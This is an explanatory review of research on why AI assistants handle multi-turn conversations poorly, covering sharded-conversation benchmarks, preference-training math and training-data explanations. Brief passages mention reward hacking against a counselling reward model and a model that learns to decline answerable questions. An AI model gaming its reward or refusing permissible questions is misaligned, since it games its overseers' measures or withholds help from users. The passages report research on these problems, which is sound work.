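# Why AI assistants do poorly in multi-turn conversation: preference training or deeper limits

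## The failures to be explained and how they are measured

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are large language models trained to reply to people. A large language model is a program that produces text a word or part of a word at a time. A conversation with an assistant consists of turns, each made up of a user's message and the assistant's reply. One turn can be enough if the user states the whole task, but people often leave things out of their first message and add them after seeing the answer. Assistants do markedly worse when they receive a task in pieces like this, even if the total information is the same. The multi-turn gap is the difference between a model's score on a task given in one message and its score on the same task spread over several. Researchers disagree about its cause. It may be a by-product of how developers train assistants, especially training on human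 preferences, or it may reflect a deeper limit in how language models handle a conversation.

An assistant that is poor at conversation may fail to ask for missing information or fail to recover from an early answer once that information arrives. Suppose a user asks for a laptop recommendation without giving a budget or purpose. An assistant that names a machine straight away has failed to ask. If the user then adds that the laptop is for video editing and must cost under $900, the assistant has all the information it needs. If it still recommends a variant of its first choice, it has failed to recover. The two failures need not occur together. A model might never ask a question but still revise its answer perfectly as facts come in, or it might ask excellent questions and then ignore the replies.

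### How a text predictor becomes an assistant

Every assistant starts as a base model, which has learned only to predict text. In this first stage, called pretraining, the developer has the model predict each next word in a vast body of writing from the words before it, then adjusts the model's internal weights to make the actual next word more likely. The resulting model can continue almost any text, but it has no particular tendency to be helpful. Given a question, it may produce an answer or more questions, depending on which is more likely to come next in written text.

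Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) repeats the guessing exercise on different text. The developer collects example conversations in which a person or another model has written the reply an assistant should give, and trains the base model to imitate those replies. The result is an instruction-tuned model, which treats a question as something to answer. Most instruction-tuned models also go through the next stage of training.

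Preference training makes a model more likely to produce replies that people, or a stand-in model, judged better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters choose the reply they prefer among several to the same prompt. The developer trains a separate reward model to predict those choices, then uses it to score the assistant's replies and trains the assistant to make high-scoring replies more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same kind of comparisons without a reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred reply against the rejected one, measured relative to a frozen copy of the model. In their common form, both methods compare single replies.

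Verifiable-reward training replaces the judge with an automatic check. The model attempts a mathematics problem or a coding task many times, and a program compares each answer with the known one or runs the code against tests. The model is then updated to make attempts like those that passed more likely. Developers rely heavily on this method to make reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they reply.

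### Failing to ask

Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, used real requests to a commercial assistant to measure models' failure to ask questions. They took 250 complete requests and made two vaguer versions of each, one that makes the task unclear and one that also removes details. For instance, a request for a five-point summary of an article becomes a request for help with the article. They recorded whether each model first replied with a question or an answer.

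All seven models nearly always answered instead of asking a question. GPT-5.4 asked most often, on 10.8% of the vaguest requests, compared with 8.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and less than 4% for each of the four open-weight models. Qwen3.5-27B asked on 2.0% of the vaguest requests and 1.6% of the complete ones, so missing information made almost no difference to how often it asked. Zhang and colleagues treat a question as the only right first move on a vague request, which is a little strict, since an assistant can also give a useful answer and state the assumption behind it. Even so, guessing seems unlikely to have been the better choice nine times out of ten.

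Models often recognise that a question is ambiguous but rarely ask for clarification. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested ten somewhat older models on 1,000 factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous, such as one about who was president that gives no year. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models labelled a clear majority of the ambiguous ones correctly, often 60–80%. When they were given only the question, at most about 5% of their replies contained a clarifying question. The 60–80% figure somewhat overstates how well the models recognise ambiguity, because many of them also called clear questions ambiguous. Even so, their judgments of ambiguity had almost no effect on their replies, since a model that acted on such judgments would ask many clarifying questions, including some unnecessary ones.

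### Failing to recover: the sharded conversation

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) ran the central experiment on the other failure in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*. They took tasks that models already solve well in one message, cut each instruction into pieces called shards, and revealed the shards one message at a time. Because the task did not change, the score on this sharded conversation is directly comparable with the single-message score.

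One of their examples is a school arithmetic problem about a boy named Jay. Cut up, it runs as follows:

1. How long until Jay is ready for the snowball fight?
2. The fight is with his sister.
3. He makes 20 snowballs an hour.
4. He wants 60.
5. Two of them melt every 15 minutes.

After four pieces of the problem, the answer appears to be 3 hours, because Jay needs 60 snowballs and makes 20 an hour. The fifth piece adds that two melt every 15 minutes, or eight an hour, so his stock grows by only 12 an hour and the correct answer is 5 hours. An assistant that has already answered 3 hours has to discard that answer.

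A language model drafted the pieces by splitting and rewording each instruction, and the researchers then reviewed every set by hand. The first piece always states the goal, and the others have to make sense in any order. The experiment compares three conditions. In FULL, the model gets the original instruction in one message. In SHARDED, it gets the pieces over several turns. In CONCAT, it gets all the reworded pieces in one message, as a bulleted list. If the rewording had lost information or made the task confusing, CONCAT scores would drop too. A model that does well on FULL and CONCAT but badly on SHARDED therefore has trouble with getting the instruction over several turns.

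In SHARDED, a cheap language model, GPT-4o-mini, plays the user. It has all the pieces of the request and sees the conversation so far. Its first message gives the goal. The assistant under test can reply in any way, and it isn't told that the request is incomplete or that more is coming. Another GPT-4o-mini component sorts the reply into one of seven types, including clarification, refusal, hedging and answer attempt. If the reply is an answer attempt, the program extracts the answer itself, such as a number or a block of code, and grades it. The simulated user then picks the remaining piece that best fits the exchange, rewords it lightly and sends it, revealing at most one piece per turn. For example, if the assistant asks whether any snowballs melt, the simulated user will probably send the piece about melting next. The conversation ends when an attempt is correct or the pieces run out.

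Each conversation gets the score of its best attempt, which is generous. Jay's assistant can answer 3 hours on the fourth turn and 5 hours on the fifth and still get full marks. With five turns, it has up to five attempts at a problem that FULL lets it try once. An early answer also counts if the assistant reached it by correctly guessing a piece it had not yet been given.

The design also keeps the two failures mostly separate. The simulated user keeps supplying pieces whether or not the assistant asks for them, so by the last turn even an assistant that never asks has everything that FULL supplies. The multi-turn gap in this experiment therefore chiefly measures failure to recover. Failure to ask contributes only indirectly, when a premature answer leaves wrong assumptions in the conversation. When the researchers told GPT-4o in advance that the user might leave things out and that it could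 ask, its SHARDED average over four tasks rose only from 59.1 to 60.2.

### Average, aptitude and unreliability

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model can solve a task on one run and botch it on the next. Laban and colleagues ran every model ten times on every instruction in every condition, which let them ask whether a lower average means that the model has become worse across the board or merely more erratic. For scores $S_1, \dots, S_N$ between 0 and 100 from $N$ runs of one instruction, they define

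$$P=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i$$

$$A=\mathrm{percentile}_{90}(S)$$

$$U=\mathrm{percentile}_{90}(S)-\mathrm{percentile}_{10}(S)$$

$P$ is average performance. $A$, aptitude, is roughly the model's score on a good run, and $U$, unreliability, is the difference between its scores on a good run and a bad one.

Suppose a model's scores in ten sharded conversations about one task are 20, 20, 35, 50, 60, 70, 75, 80, 90 and 90. They add up to 590, so $P = 59$. The 90th percentile is 90 and the 10th is 20, so $A = 90$ and $U = 70$. If the same model had scored $P = 91$, $A = 95$ and $U = 10$ with the task in one message, its average would be 32 points lower in the sharded conversations. Its good runs would be nearly as good, but its bad runs would be much worse, with the 10th percentile falling from 85 to 20.

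The measures are cruder on pass-or-fail tasks, which make up four of the six in the experiment. Each of the ten runs of an instruction scores either 0 or 100, so $U$ is 100 as soon as there are at least two passes and two failures, and 0 if all ten runs agree. If an instruction goes from ten passes to six, $U$ rises from 0 to 100 while $A$ stays at 100. High unreliability is thus partly the result of a lower average when the failures are scattered across runs. It still rules out the possibility that models lost the ability to do certain tasks at all once the tasks came in pieces, because those tasks would then fail on every run and $A$ would fall.

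### What the experiment found

The main experiment tested 15 models, from the small Llama-3.1-8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, on six tasks: writing Python functions, writing database queries, writing calls to software tools, solving school mathematics problems, captioning tables, and summarizing sets of documents with citations. Each task had 90 to 120 instructions. In total, the experiment ran more than 200,000 simulated conversations and cost around $5,000.

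Every model did worse in SHARDED than in FULL on every task, with an average drop of 39% of the FULL score. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 90.2 to 64.3 on the mathematics problems, a loss of 26 points, or 29%. Averaged over tasks, the drop ranged from 34% for Llama 4 Scout to about 50% for OLMo-2-13B. Surprisingly, models that were stronger on single messages did not drop much less. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, fell about as far as the others.

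CONCAT scores averaged about 95% of FULL, so the rewording explains little of the drop in SHARDED. Some of that closeness comes from selection, since the researchers kept an instruction only if its CONCAT score reached at least 80% of its FULL score in preliminary runs. But the drop in SHARDED is far larger than any rewording effect the filter could have let through. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) similarly reports that, on five question-answering datasets, CONCAT kept 94.3% of FULL performance for the largest model in each family.

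The drop comes partly from lower aptitude but mostly from more erratic behaviour. Aptitude fell by 16% on average (15% in the paper's opening figure), while unreliability rose by 112%, from about 24 points to about 50. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models in the test, the 90th-percentile score fell from 83 to 71 and the 10th-percentile score from 70 to 20. Laban and colleagues call the loss of aptitude minor. A 12-point drop on the good runs still matters, but their emphasis on unreliability is understandable given the 50-point drop on the bad ones.

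To check whether the drop in performance depends on revealing only one small fact per message, the researchers also varied the number of pieces. They split each of 31 instructions into anything from one piece to eight and tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini as the assistants. Two pieces were enough to lower scores sharply. GPT-4o's 10th-percentile score was 81 with everything in one message, 38 with two pieces and 19 with eight. These instructions were unusually intricate, since each had to be divisible into eight pieces, and performance on a simpler request might drop less after a single follow-up. Even so, the gap does not depend on long conversations or on splitting the instruction into very small pieces.

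Reducing randomness does not eliminate the unreliability either. Temperature is the setting that controls how much chance enters the choice of each word, and at zero the model should always choose the most likely word. Setting it to zero cut GPT-4o's unreliability in FULL from 17.8 to 2.8. In sharded conversations, with both the assistant and the simulated user at zero, unreliability was still about 30 for both GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Current models are not perfectly repeatable even at zero, and a one-word difference in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation. Small differences have much less opportunity to build up in a single turn.

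It is less certain how well these results carry over to real users. The components that play the user and read the answers made errors in fewer than 5% of the conversations that the researchers checked by hand, and the errors hurt the assistant in fewer than 2%. The larger doubt is whether the simulated user behaves like a real one. Laban and colleagues think their figures understate the problem, because the simulated user never gives up, never wanders off and always supplies every fact in the end. But the figures could also overstate it, because the simulated user seldom objects to a wrong answer and just gives the next fact. A person who knew about the melting and read "3 hours" might well say that this can't be right, and the experiment doesn't show how much such a remark would help.

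### Newer models

The models in that experiment are now old. *Announcing the ICLR 2026 Outstanding Papers* (Kamath, Artzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the committee that gave the paper an Outstanding Paper award at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, discussed this concern and judged that the conclusions still applied. Laban has since rerun the six tasks on models from GPT-5 onward. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the drop shrank from 39% to 33%, measured against CONCAT for the newer models, and Python tasks improved most.

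The set of models changes more in Intent-Eval, a benchmark from the autumn of 2026. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, adapted 414 of the Laban tasks (tool calls, code, database queries and mathematics) and ran eight models on them, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6-Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and an old 8-billion-parameter Llama. The eight models averaged 91.73% when the task came in one message and 55.43% when the same task was spread over several turns.

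That is a fall of 36 points, or about 40% of the single-message score. The methods differ too much from those behind the older 39% for the two figures to show whether models have improved. Chen and colleagues grade only the final reply, so a model that finds the right answer and then spoils it gets nothing, whereas the Laban scoring would have given it full marks. Their single message also uses the original wording, with no counterpart to CONCAT, so the 36 points include any loss caused by the rewording. In the database results, five of the eight models are between 42% and 43%, which looks more like the effect of a shared set of tasks that nearly every model fails than like five models having equal trouble with the conversation. Missing information is probably not the reason, because a check of the simulated user found that 98.6% of the messages meant to convey a piece of the task did so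 properly. It seems safe to conclude that the failure persists in late-2026 models, but its exact size depends on the scoring.

Intent-Eval also varies what the user does during the conversation. When the user interrupts with two questions about a requirement that does not change, the average falls from 55.43% to 51.00%. In two other versions, the user proposes a change, for instance that a chef bought two bags of onions instead of four. Models average 49.88% on the revised task if the user accepts the change, and 47.37% on the original task if the user rejects it. An explicitly withdrawn suggestion therefore lowers the average by eight points. Not all of this drop comes from spreading the task over several turns, since a withdrawn suggestion at the end of a complete single message lowers the average by 7.5 points.

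### Five explanations

Researchers have proposed five explanations for these failures, and more than one can be true. Zhang and colleagues point to training that judges one reply at a time, which rewards a direct answer but gives little or no credit for a clarifying question that helps two turns later. Kamath and colleagues point to the training data, most of which is plain text or single exchanges, so models may have seen too few conversations in which a task takes shape gradually. Models may also use long contexts poorly and lose track of facts from the middle of a conversation, even though the full text is still available to them. They may also commit to earlier answers, so that "3 hours" stays in the conversation and influences what the model writes after the melting comes up. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points to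 the gap between what users mean and what they type, which can be so wide that the model has to guess at information nobody has given it.

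## The case that rewarding one reply at a time discourages questions

A clarifying question helps only after the user answers it and the assistant uses the answer to give a better reply. Ordinary preference training scores the question before either happens, and several groups of researchers think this is why assistants guess instead of asking.

Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues (2024), in *STaR-GATE*, argue that RLHF, DPO and similar training methods push a model towards good single replies, so it learns to answer from the user's first message alone. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, put more weight on the raters. Raters comparing candidate replies have difficulty judging how much a question would help, and a complete answer built on an unsupported assumption can easily look better. Su and Cardie use the same idea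 to explain why models that can recognise ambiguity seldom mention it. These explanations are hypotheses. Zhang, Knox and Choi call theirs speculation, and Su and Cardie tested finished models without varying the training.

### Where the value of a question disappears

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the standard formulas. Write $x$ for the prompt and $y$ for the assistant's reply. The Bradley-Terry model, a common model of choices between pairs, gives each reply a hidden quality $r(x,y)$ and assumes that raters prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability

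$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

Two equally good replies each win half the time, and a reply that is better by 1 wins about 73% of the time. The developer fits a reward model $r_\phi$ that makes the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible, then trains the assistant $\pi$ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi(y\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

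The first term is the average reward of the assistant's replies to prompts from a collection $D$. The second penalizes drift from the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The KL divergence measures the drift, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

When the reply $y$ is a clarifying question, the reward model receives only the prompt $x$ and the question. Its input doesn't include the user's answer or the improved reply that follows, because neither has been written yet. DPO optimizes the same objective, so it leaves them out too.

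People often call this single-turn training, which is slightly misleading because the prompt $x$ can already contain a long conversation. "Single-turn" refers to the reward horizon, the number of future turns that count towards the reward for the present reply, which here is zero. A developer could train only on twenty-turn conversations and still give a question no credit for the answer it leads to.

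The formulas do, however, allow a question to score highly. A rater who imagines the rest of the conversation can score the question by its likely result, and the reward model will learn to do the same. The argument therefore depends on whether raters, or the models that stand in for them, undervalue questions in practice.

### A worked example

Suppose a request has two readings, with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. A right answer is worth 1 to the user and a wrong one 0, and having to answer a question subtracts 0.1 for the time and patience it takes. If the assistant guesses the more likely reading, its reply is worth 0.7 on average. If it asks, the user says which reading they meant and gets the right answer one turn later, which is worth 1 − 0.1 = 0.9.

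A rater who sees only the next reply compares the guess with a question that contains no answer. The guess looks complete, and a rater who hasn't noticed the second reading will think it is correct. If the rater gives the question 0.5, the guess wins by 0.2, even though it should lose by 0.2 over two turns.

An error of that size can nearly eliminate questions. Rafailov and colleagues derive the best possible solution to the training objective, and it follows from their result that the odds of a question $q$ against an answer $a$ become

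$$\frac{\pi(q\mid x)}{\pi(a\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(q\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid x)}\;\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,q)-r(x,a)}{\beta}\right)$$

Suppose the starting model asks this question 20% of the time and makes this guess the other 80%. With $\beta=0.1$ and the values above as rewards, the rater's mistake multiplies the odds of asking by $e^{-2}$, so the model ends up asking about 3% of the time. With the two-turn values, it would ask about 65% of the time.

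Showing raters the second turn might not be enough to remove the bias against questions. Suppose ten raters made the request themselves, seven meaning the first reading and three the second, and each sees both conversations to the end. The seven prefer the reply that guesses the first reading, which is worth 1 to them, over the question, which is worth 0.9 because it delays their answer. The other three prefer the question, 0.9 to 0. The guess wins the vote 7–3, although the question has the higher average value, 0.9 to 0.7. Pairwise comparisons record which reply a rater preferred but not by how much, so a reward model fitted to these votes would still favour guessing.

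### When a question is worth its cost

More generally, let reading $i$ have probability $p_i$, let $u(a,i)$ be the value of answer $a$ under that reading, and let $c$ be the cost of asking. If the user's reply settles the reading, the assistant should ask when

$$c<\sum_i p_i\max_a u(a,i)-\max_a\sum_i p_i\,u(a,i)$$

The right-hand side is how well the assistant could do if it knew which reading the user meant, minus the best it can do without knowing. When answers are either right or wrong, the condition becomes $c<1-p$, where $p$ is the probability of the most likely reading. In the example, 0.1 is less than 0.3, so asking is better. If both readings have nearly the same best answer, the right-hand side is close to zero, and asking is pointless no matter how ambiguous the wording is.

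Asking a question may also fail to improve the answer. If the assistant is right with probability $p$ without asking and $s$ after asking, and each question carries a penalty $c$, asking earns more reward only when $s-c>p$. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) gives an example from a task in which a system must work out what a user is referring to. One policy asked questions and reached an accuracy of 0.782, no better than the 0.792 of a policy that never asked. Because questions were penalized, its reward was lower, 0.486 against 0.584. A policy that asked in every ambiguous case and in none of the clear ones earned a reward of 0.938.

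The formulas so far treat a wrong guess as final, but in a conversation the user can object. Suppose correcting a wrong guess reduces the conversation's value to the user by a total of $d$. Guessing is then worth $1-(1-p)d$, and asking is better only if $c<(1-p)d$. In the example, $d$ has to be more than a third of the value of a right answer. If a correction reduces the value by no more than a question does, guessing first is never worse, because only wrong guesses need correcting. The case for asking thus depends on wrong guesses doing a lot of harm, and they do more harm when the assistant is bad at recovering from them.

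### How often people and models ask

*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-3.5 with people in 300 conversations about emotional support, English lessons and charity donations. At each of the expert's turns, GPT-3.5 received the same conversation so far and wrote the next message. GPT-4 then labelled the messages for clarifying questions, follow-up questions and acknowledgements. These are grounding acts, which are utterances that check or build shared understanding.

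The model's turns were 77.5% less likely than the human turns to contain a grounding act. That figure averages reductions of 64% for follow-up questions, 83% for acknowledgements and 85% for clarifying questions, so it partly reflects fewer remarks like "I see" rather than fewer questions. The human experts rarely asked clarifying questions either, doing so in fewer than 4% of their turns in every setting. Follow-up questions were much more common. In the emotional support conversations, 28% of human turns contained one, compared with 11% of GPT-3.5's.

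GPT-3.5-instruct, which OpenAI trained by an older procedure, asked follow-up questions in 29% of its turns, about as often as people did. OpenAI's training is secret, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference between the models mattered. But Shaikh and colleagues also found that preference training made open models' use of grounding acts less like people's.

The evidence from logs of real conversations is more mixed. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) found that users of ChatGPT and Bing Chat clarified in 6% of their turns and the assistants in only 2%. Users also asked about 16 times as many follow-up questions as the assistants did. But in a third set of conversations, in which a person played the assistant, that person also clarified in only 2% of turns. The difference in corrections was larger, as users had to correct the models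 in 18% of their turns and the human assistant in 3%. The tasks were not the same, so the comparison is rough. Still, a low rate of clarifying questions doesn't prove a fault, since a human assistant with the same rate needed far less correction.

Requests that call for a question are a more telling test. The same researchers built a benchmark, RIFTS, from 1,740 opening messages to ChatGPT, using a trained model to predict whether the user would later have to correct, clarify or follow up. Seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, took the appropriate initiative on 2.22% of the messages that needed it. They answered directly on 96% of the messages that needed no initiative.

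### Whether preference labels count against questions

Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues also looked for questions in UltraFeedback, a preference dataset labeled by a language model. Questions appeared in 13.77% of the preferred replies and 18.35% of the rejected ones. If there were equal numbers of preferred and rejected replies, about 43% of the replies containing a question were preferred.

The handicap is real but mild, and its cause is uncertain. The count included every question, even a closing offer of more help, and did not separate vague requests from clear ones. A weak model that misreads a request may also produce a question and a bad answer, and lose because of the answer. Because no person chose the labels, the count can't show what human raters dislike.

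Human raters have had instructions that support both asking and guessing. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on ChatGPT's forerunner InstructGPT, reproduces OpenAI's guidance for its final evaluations. Asking for clarification counts as helpful if an instruction is "too confusing", but so does answering the question the user meant to ask. "Too confusing" is a high bar. A request with two readings, with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, may be easy to understand, so a conscientious rater could follow this guidance and still choose the guess. However, this guidance was for evaluation. Raters labelling the training data were told to put helpfulness first, and their instructions changed during the project, according to the paper.

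More recent work suggests that reward models do not always give lower scores to replies that ask questions. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes training a counselling assistant against a preference reward model. The penalties added during training include one for replies that ask two or more distinct questions, and another for questions that make the user choose between the assistant's own interpretations. These penalties would hardly be needed if the reward model generally gave questions low scores. However, people expect counsellors to ask questions, and the same reward model might score a question about a coding request quite differently.

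Models also readily learn to decline questions when the reward favours it. In *Abstain-R1* (2026), which uses verifiable-reward training, a model that was not penalised for declining answerable questions declined many more of them, and its accuracy on those questions fell sharply. This makes it plausible that rewards could have pushed assistants towards answering instead. None of these studies tests this more directly by comparing the scores that a commercial assistant's reward model gives to a good question and a confident guess.

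### Labels that look one turn ahead

Zhang, Knox and Choi changed the preference labels. One of their examples is the question "Who is the highest paid football player?" GPT-4 named the soccer players Cristiano Ronaldo and Karim Benzema, while Gemini named Joe Burrow, an American football quarterback. If an assistant instead asks which sport the user means, a rater who sees only that reply can't give it credit for the right answers it would lead to.

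Their method continues the conversation for another exchange. Several simulated users, each expecting a different answer, reply to the clarifying question, and the model then answers each of them. The question's score is the share of users who get the answer they expected. With one soccer fan and one fan of American football, a good question scores 1 and either direct answer scores 0.5, so the question is preferred. If a direct answer scores as high as the question, the direct answer is preferred, which discourages needless questions. Scoring by the share of satisfied users also avoids the 7–3 vote in the earlier example.

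To test the labels, the researchers used SFT to teach three base models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, to ask clarifying questions. They then trained the models with DPO on pairs of candidate questions, changing only how each pair was ranked. One ranking came from an existing reward model trained on 3.8 million single-turn preferences, and another from the two-turn labels. The table shows F1 scores, which measure how well the final answers matched what the users expected on a scale from 0 to 100.

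| Base model | SFT only | DPO with single-turn reward model | DPO with two-turn labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 25.9 | 28.3 | 32.8 |
| Llama 3 | 31.5 | 30.9 | 36.5 |
| Gemma | 28.8 | 29.5 | 33.9 |

The single-turn reward model improved the scores by less than a point on average, while the two-turn labels improved them by nearly six. So a reward model trained on isolated replies was poor at identifying which question would help, as the argument predicts. But the experiment compared questions only with other questions, so it does not show that the reward model scores answers higher than questions.

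Another version of the models could either ask a question or answer. Training with two-turn labels raised how often they asked from 12% to 56% of requests for Llama 2, from 40% to 57% for Llama 3 and from 43% to 61% for Gemma. Their F1 scores rose by 3.0, 0.9 and 4.3 points, respectively. Training that takes the next turn into account can therefore produce more questions and somewhat better answers. No matching version was trained with single-turn labels, so it is unclear whether those labels would have reduced asking.

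The simulated users may also have made questions look more useful than they are. Each one had access to the answer it was supposed to want, and questions improved the results even on unambiguous requests, where there should be little to clarify. Llama 2 scored 25.4 on those requests when it answered directly and 38.3 when it asked a question first. Zhang, Knox and Choi conclude that questions can help a model find the right answer in general. The simulated replies may also have contained hints, even though the researchers filtered out replies that gave the answer away. Real users who don't know the answer can give fewer hints.

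### OpenAI's published guidelines

Developers may intend assistants to skip some questions. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, originally had the heading "Ask clarifying questions when necessary", which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. The version he discusses in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* has "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate" instead. The newer wording leaves the assistant more room to guess, as long as it says what it is assuming.

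Examples in the October 2025 version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) fit this reading. When a user reports dizziness on standing up, the approved reply gives the typical explanation, mentions other possible causes and says when to see a doctor, without first asking about symptoms. When a user asks the assistant to analyze customer feedback and post the analysis to a public blog, the approved reply lays out a plan and asks for agreement first, because publication could expose private information. The assistant is expected to ask when a mistake would do serious harm, which roughly matches the condition $c<(1-p)d$. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, call the document a "north star", so it is better evidence of what OpenAI wants than of what its training achieves.

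### Whether users would rather have a quick answer

Raters who choose the guess are not making a mistake if people prefer a provisional answer that they can correct. In *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) measured both the wrong assumptions a model makes and the number of turns it needs. Their simulated user has a short list of preferences, corrects any assumption that conflicts with them and answers any question about them. Without special instructions, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 tended to answer straight away. On ambiguous factual questions, GPT-5.4 averaged 0.81 wrong assumptions and 1.90 turns per conversation.

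When the researchers told GPT-5.4 to ask whenever it detected ambiguity, wrong assumptions fell to 0.28 per conversation. But conversations grew to 4.20 turns, repeated questions rose from 0.12 to 1.83 per conversation, and accuracy fell from 63.5% to 59.8%. There were only 1.26 preferences to settle on average, so most of the extra turns were wasted. The instruction worked better for requests to draw charts, where it cut wrong assumptions from 1.16 to 0.73, added half a turn and left accuracy about the same. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026), a benchmark that penalizes models for asking questions, similarly reports that Llama 4 Scout often worked out what the user wanted but lost reward through long, inefficient conversations.

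Much of the problem seems to come from asking questions badly. Dutta and colleagues also wrote a more careful prompt, based on recurring mistakes in 600 earlier conversations. With it, GPT-5.4 averaged 2.10 turns on the factual questions and reached 64.7% accuracy, and the share of conversations with no wrong assumption and no wasted question rose from 32% to 39%. This modest gain came without the long runs of questions.

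Their simulated user also makes guessing look less risky, because it notices every wrong assumption and says exactly what is wrong. In one of their examples, a request about senior employees, seniority could mean age, rank or years of service. A real user who receives a plausible list may never discover that the assistant sorted by age. Users who do notice a mistake may have to correct it more than once. In the ChatGPT logs, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues found that 12% of conversations opened with a message that restated or corrected an earlier request, and that after such a message the next one was also a correction or restatement 30% of the time. Difficult requests probably account for some of that increase, but the figures don't suggest that one correction is usually enough. The preference for quick answers is therefore a good reason not to ask about everything, but it is a weaker defence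 of assistants that almost never ask.

### What the reward horizon leaves unexplained

The argument explains failure to recover less well. By the last turn of a sharded conversation, the prompt $x$ contains every fact that the assistant needs. No future turn matters, so the length of the reward horizon makes no difference. A rater looking at one turn should score the correct answer highest. Rewarding one reply at a time should therefore teach models to recover, provided that the training prompts include such conversations.

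Rewarding one reply at a time could still do harm early in a conversation, by encouraging the premature answer that the model later fails to abandon. That would explain why the model answered "3 hours" in the conversation about Jay's snowballs, but not why it kept that answer after being told that the snowballs were melting. Telling GPT-4o that it could ask questions also raised its average score in the sharded conversations by only about a point, though an instruction is a weaker intervention than retraining.

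It is also unclear whether preference training created the habit of answering instead of asking. Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues cite earlier work showing that models tend to follow instructions even before being trained to, and suggest that pretraining text contains many examples of instruction-following. The starting point matters because, in the odds formula, the reward only multiplies the model's existing odds of asking. In the worked example, correct two-turn rewards raised the share of the time a model asked from 20% to 65%. If the model had started at 1%, the same rewards would have raised it to only about 7%.

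## The case that models have seen too few real conversations

Models may seldom ask questions or take back answers because their training text contains few examples of either. This explanation combines three claims that can be true or false separately:

- Pretraining text contains little dialogue in which people work out a task together.
- Fine-tuning sets consist mostly of single exchanges, or of dialogues that a model made up.
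- Even sets with plenty of turns rarely show a speaker withdrawing an earlier answer.

### What a model learns from examples

Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning both minimise the same kind of loss:

$$L=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p_\theta(w_t\mid w_{<t})$$

$w_t$ is a token (a word or part of a word), $w_{<t}$ is everything before it, and $p_\theta$ is the probability the model gave it. In pretraining, the sum covers all the text. In SFT, it usually covers only the assistant's replies, with the user's messages as context. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data. If 5% of the replies to vague requests in the data are questions, a model that imitates the data perfectly will also produce a question 5% of the time, whether or not asking is wise.

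When dialogue is scarce in the training data, a model has fewer examples to learn its patterns from. Dialogue's small share of the data does less harm in itself, because each prediction depends on the context. A model that recognises a tutoring session should continue it as tutors do, even if such sessions make up one page in ten thousand.

Averaging over tokens also gives short replies little weight. In a conversation with a 10-token clarifying question and a 490-token answer, the question contributes 2% of the terms in the loss. The *Megrez2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a loss that averages within each turn first, so the question and the answer would count equally. The report attributes better accuracy in complex multi-turn conversations to this change.

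### Dialogue in pretraining text

The claim about pretraining is plausible but hard to check. Articles, manuals and textbooks record the results of people's work and leave out most of the discussion behind it. *MIMESIS* (2026), a project to train realistic simulated users, gives a rough idea of how much human–assistant conversation researchers can collect. It trained on 9.51 billion tokens from 62 collections of these conversations. That is less than 0.1% of a pretraining corpus of ten trillion tokens, a typical order of magnitude for large models.

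However, this leaves out other useful dialogue in pretraining text, such as forum threads, interviews and transcripts, in which people ask what others mean and change their minds. Without a count of those, the claim rests mainly on an impression of what people write down.

### Turn counts in fine-tuning sets

Public fine-tuning sets are easier to count. *Fixing It in Post* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) labelled two widely used ones. Tulu-3-SFT-Mix has 0.94 million examples, 95% of them single exchanges, and almost no multi-turn mathematics. SmolTalk has about 1.1 million examples, and 70% have more than one turn. Many of those come from a synthetic collection of three-turn conversations.

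So not all fine-tuning sets are mostly single-turn. OLMo-2-13B, which was fine-tuned on a version of the Tulu mixture, had the largest average drop in the Laban experiment. That result is suggestive, but OLMo-2-13B was one of 15 models and differed from the others in much more than its fine-tuning data.

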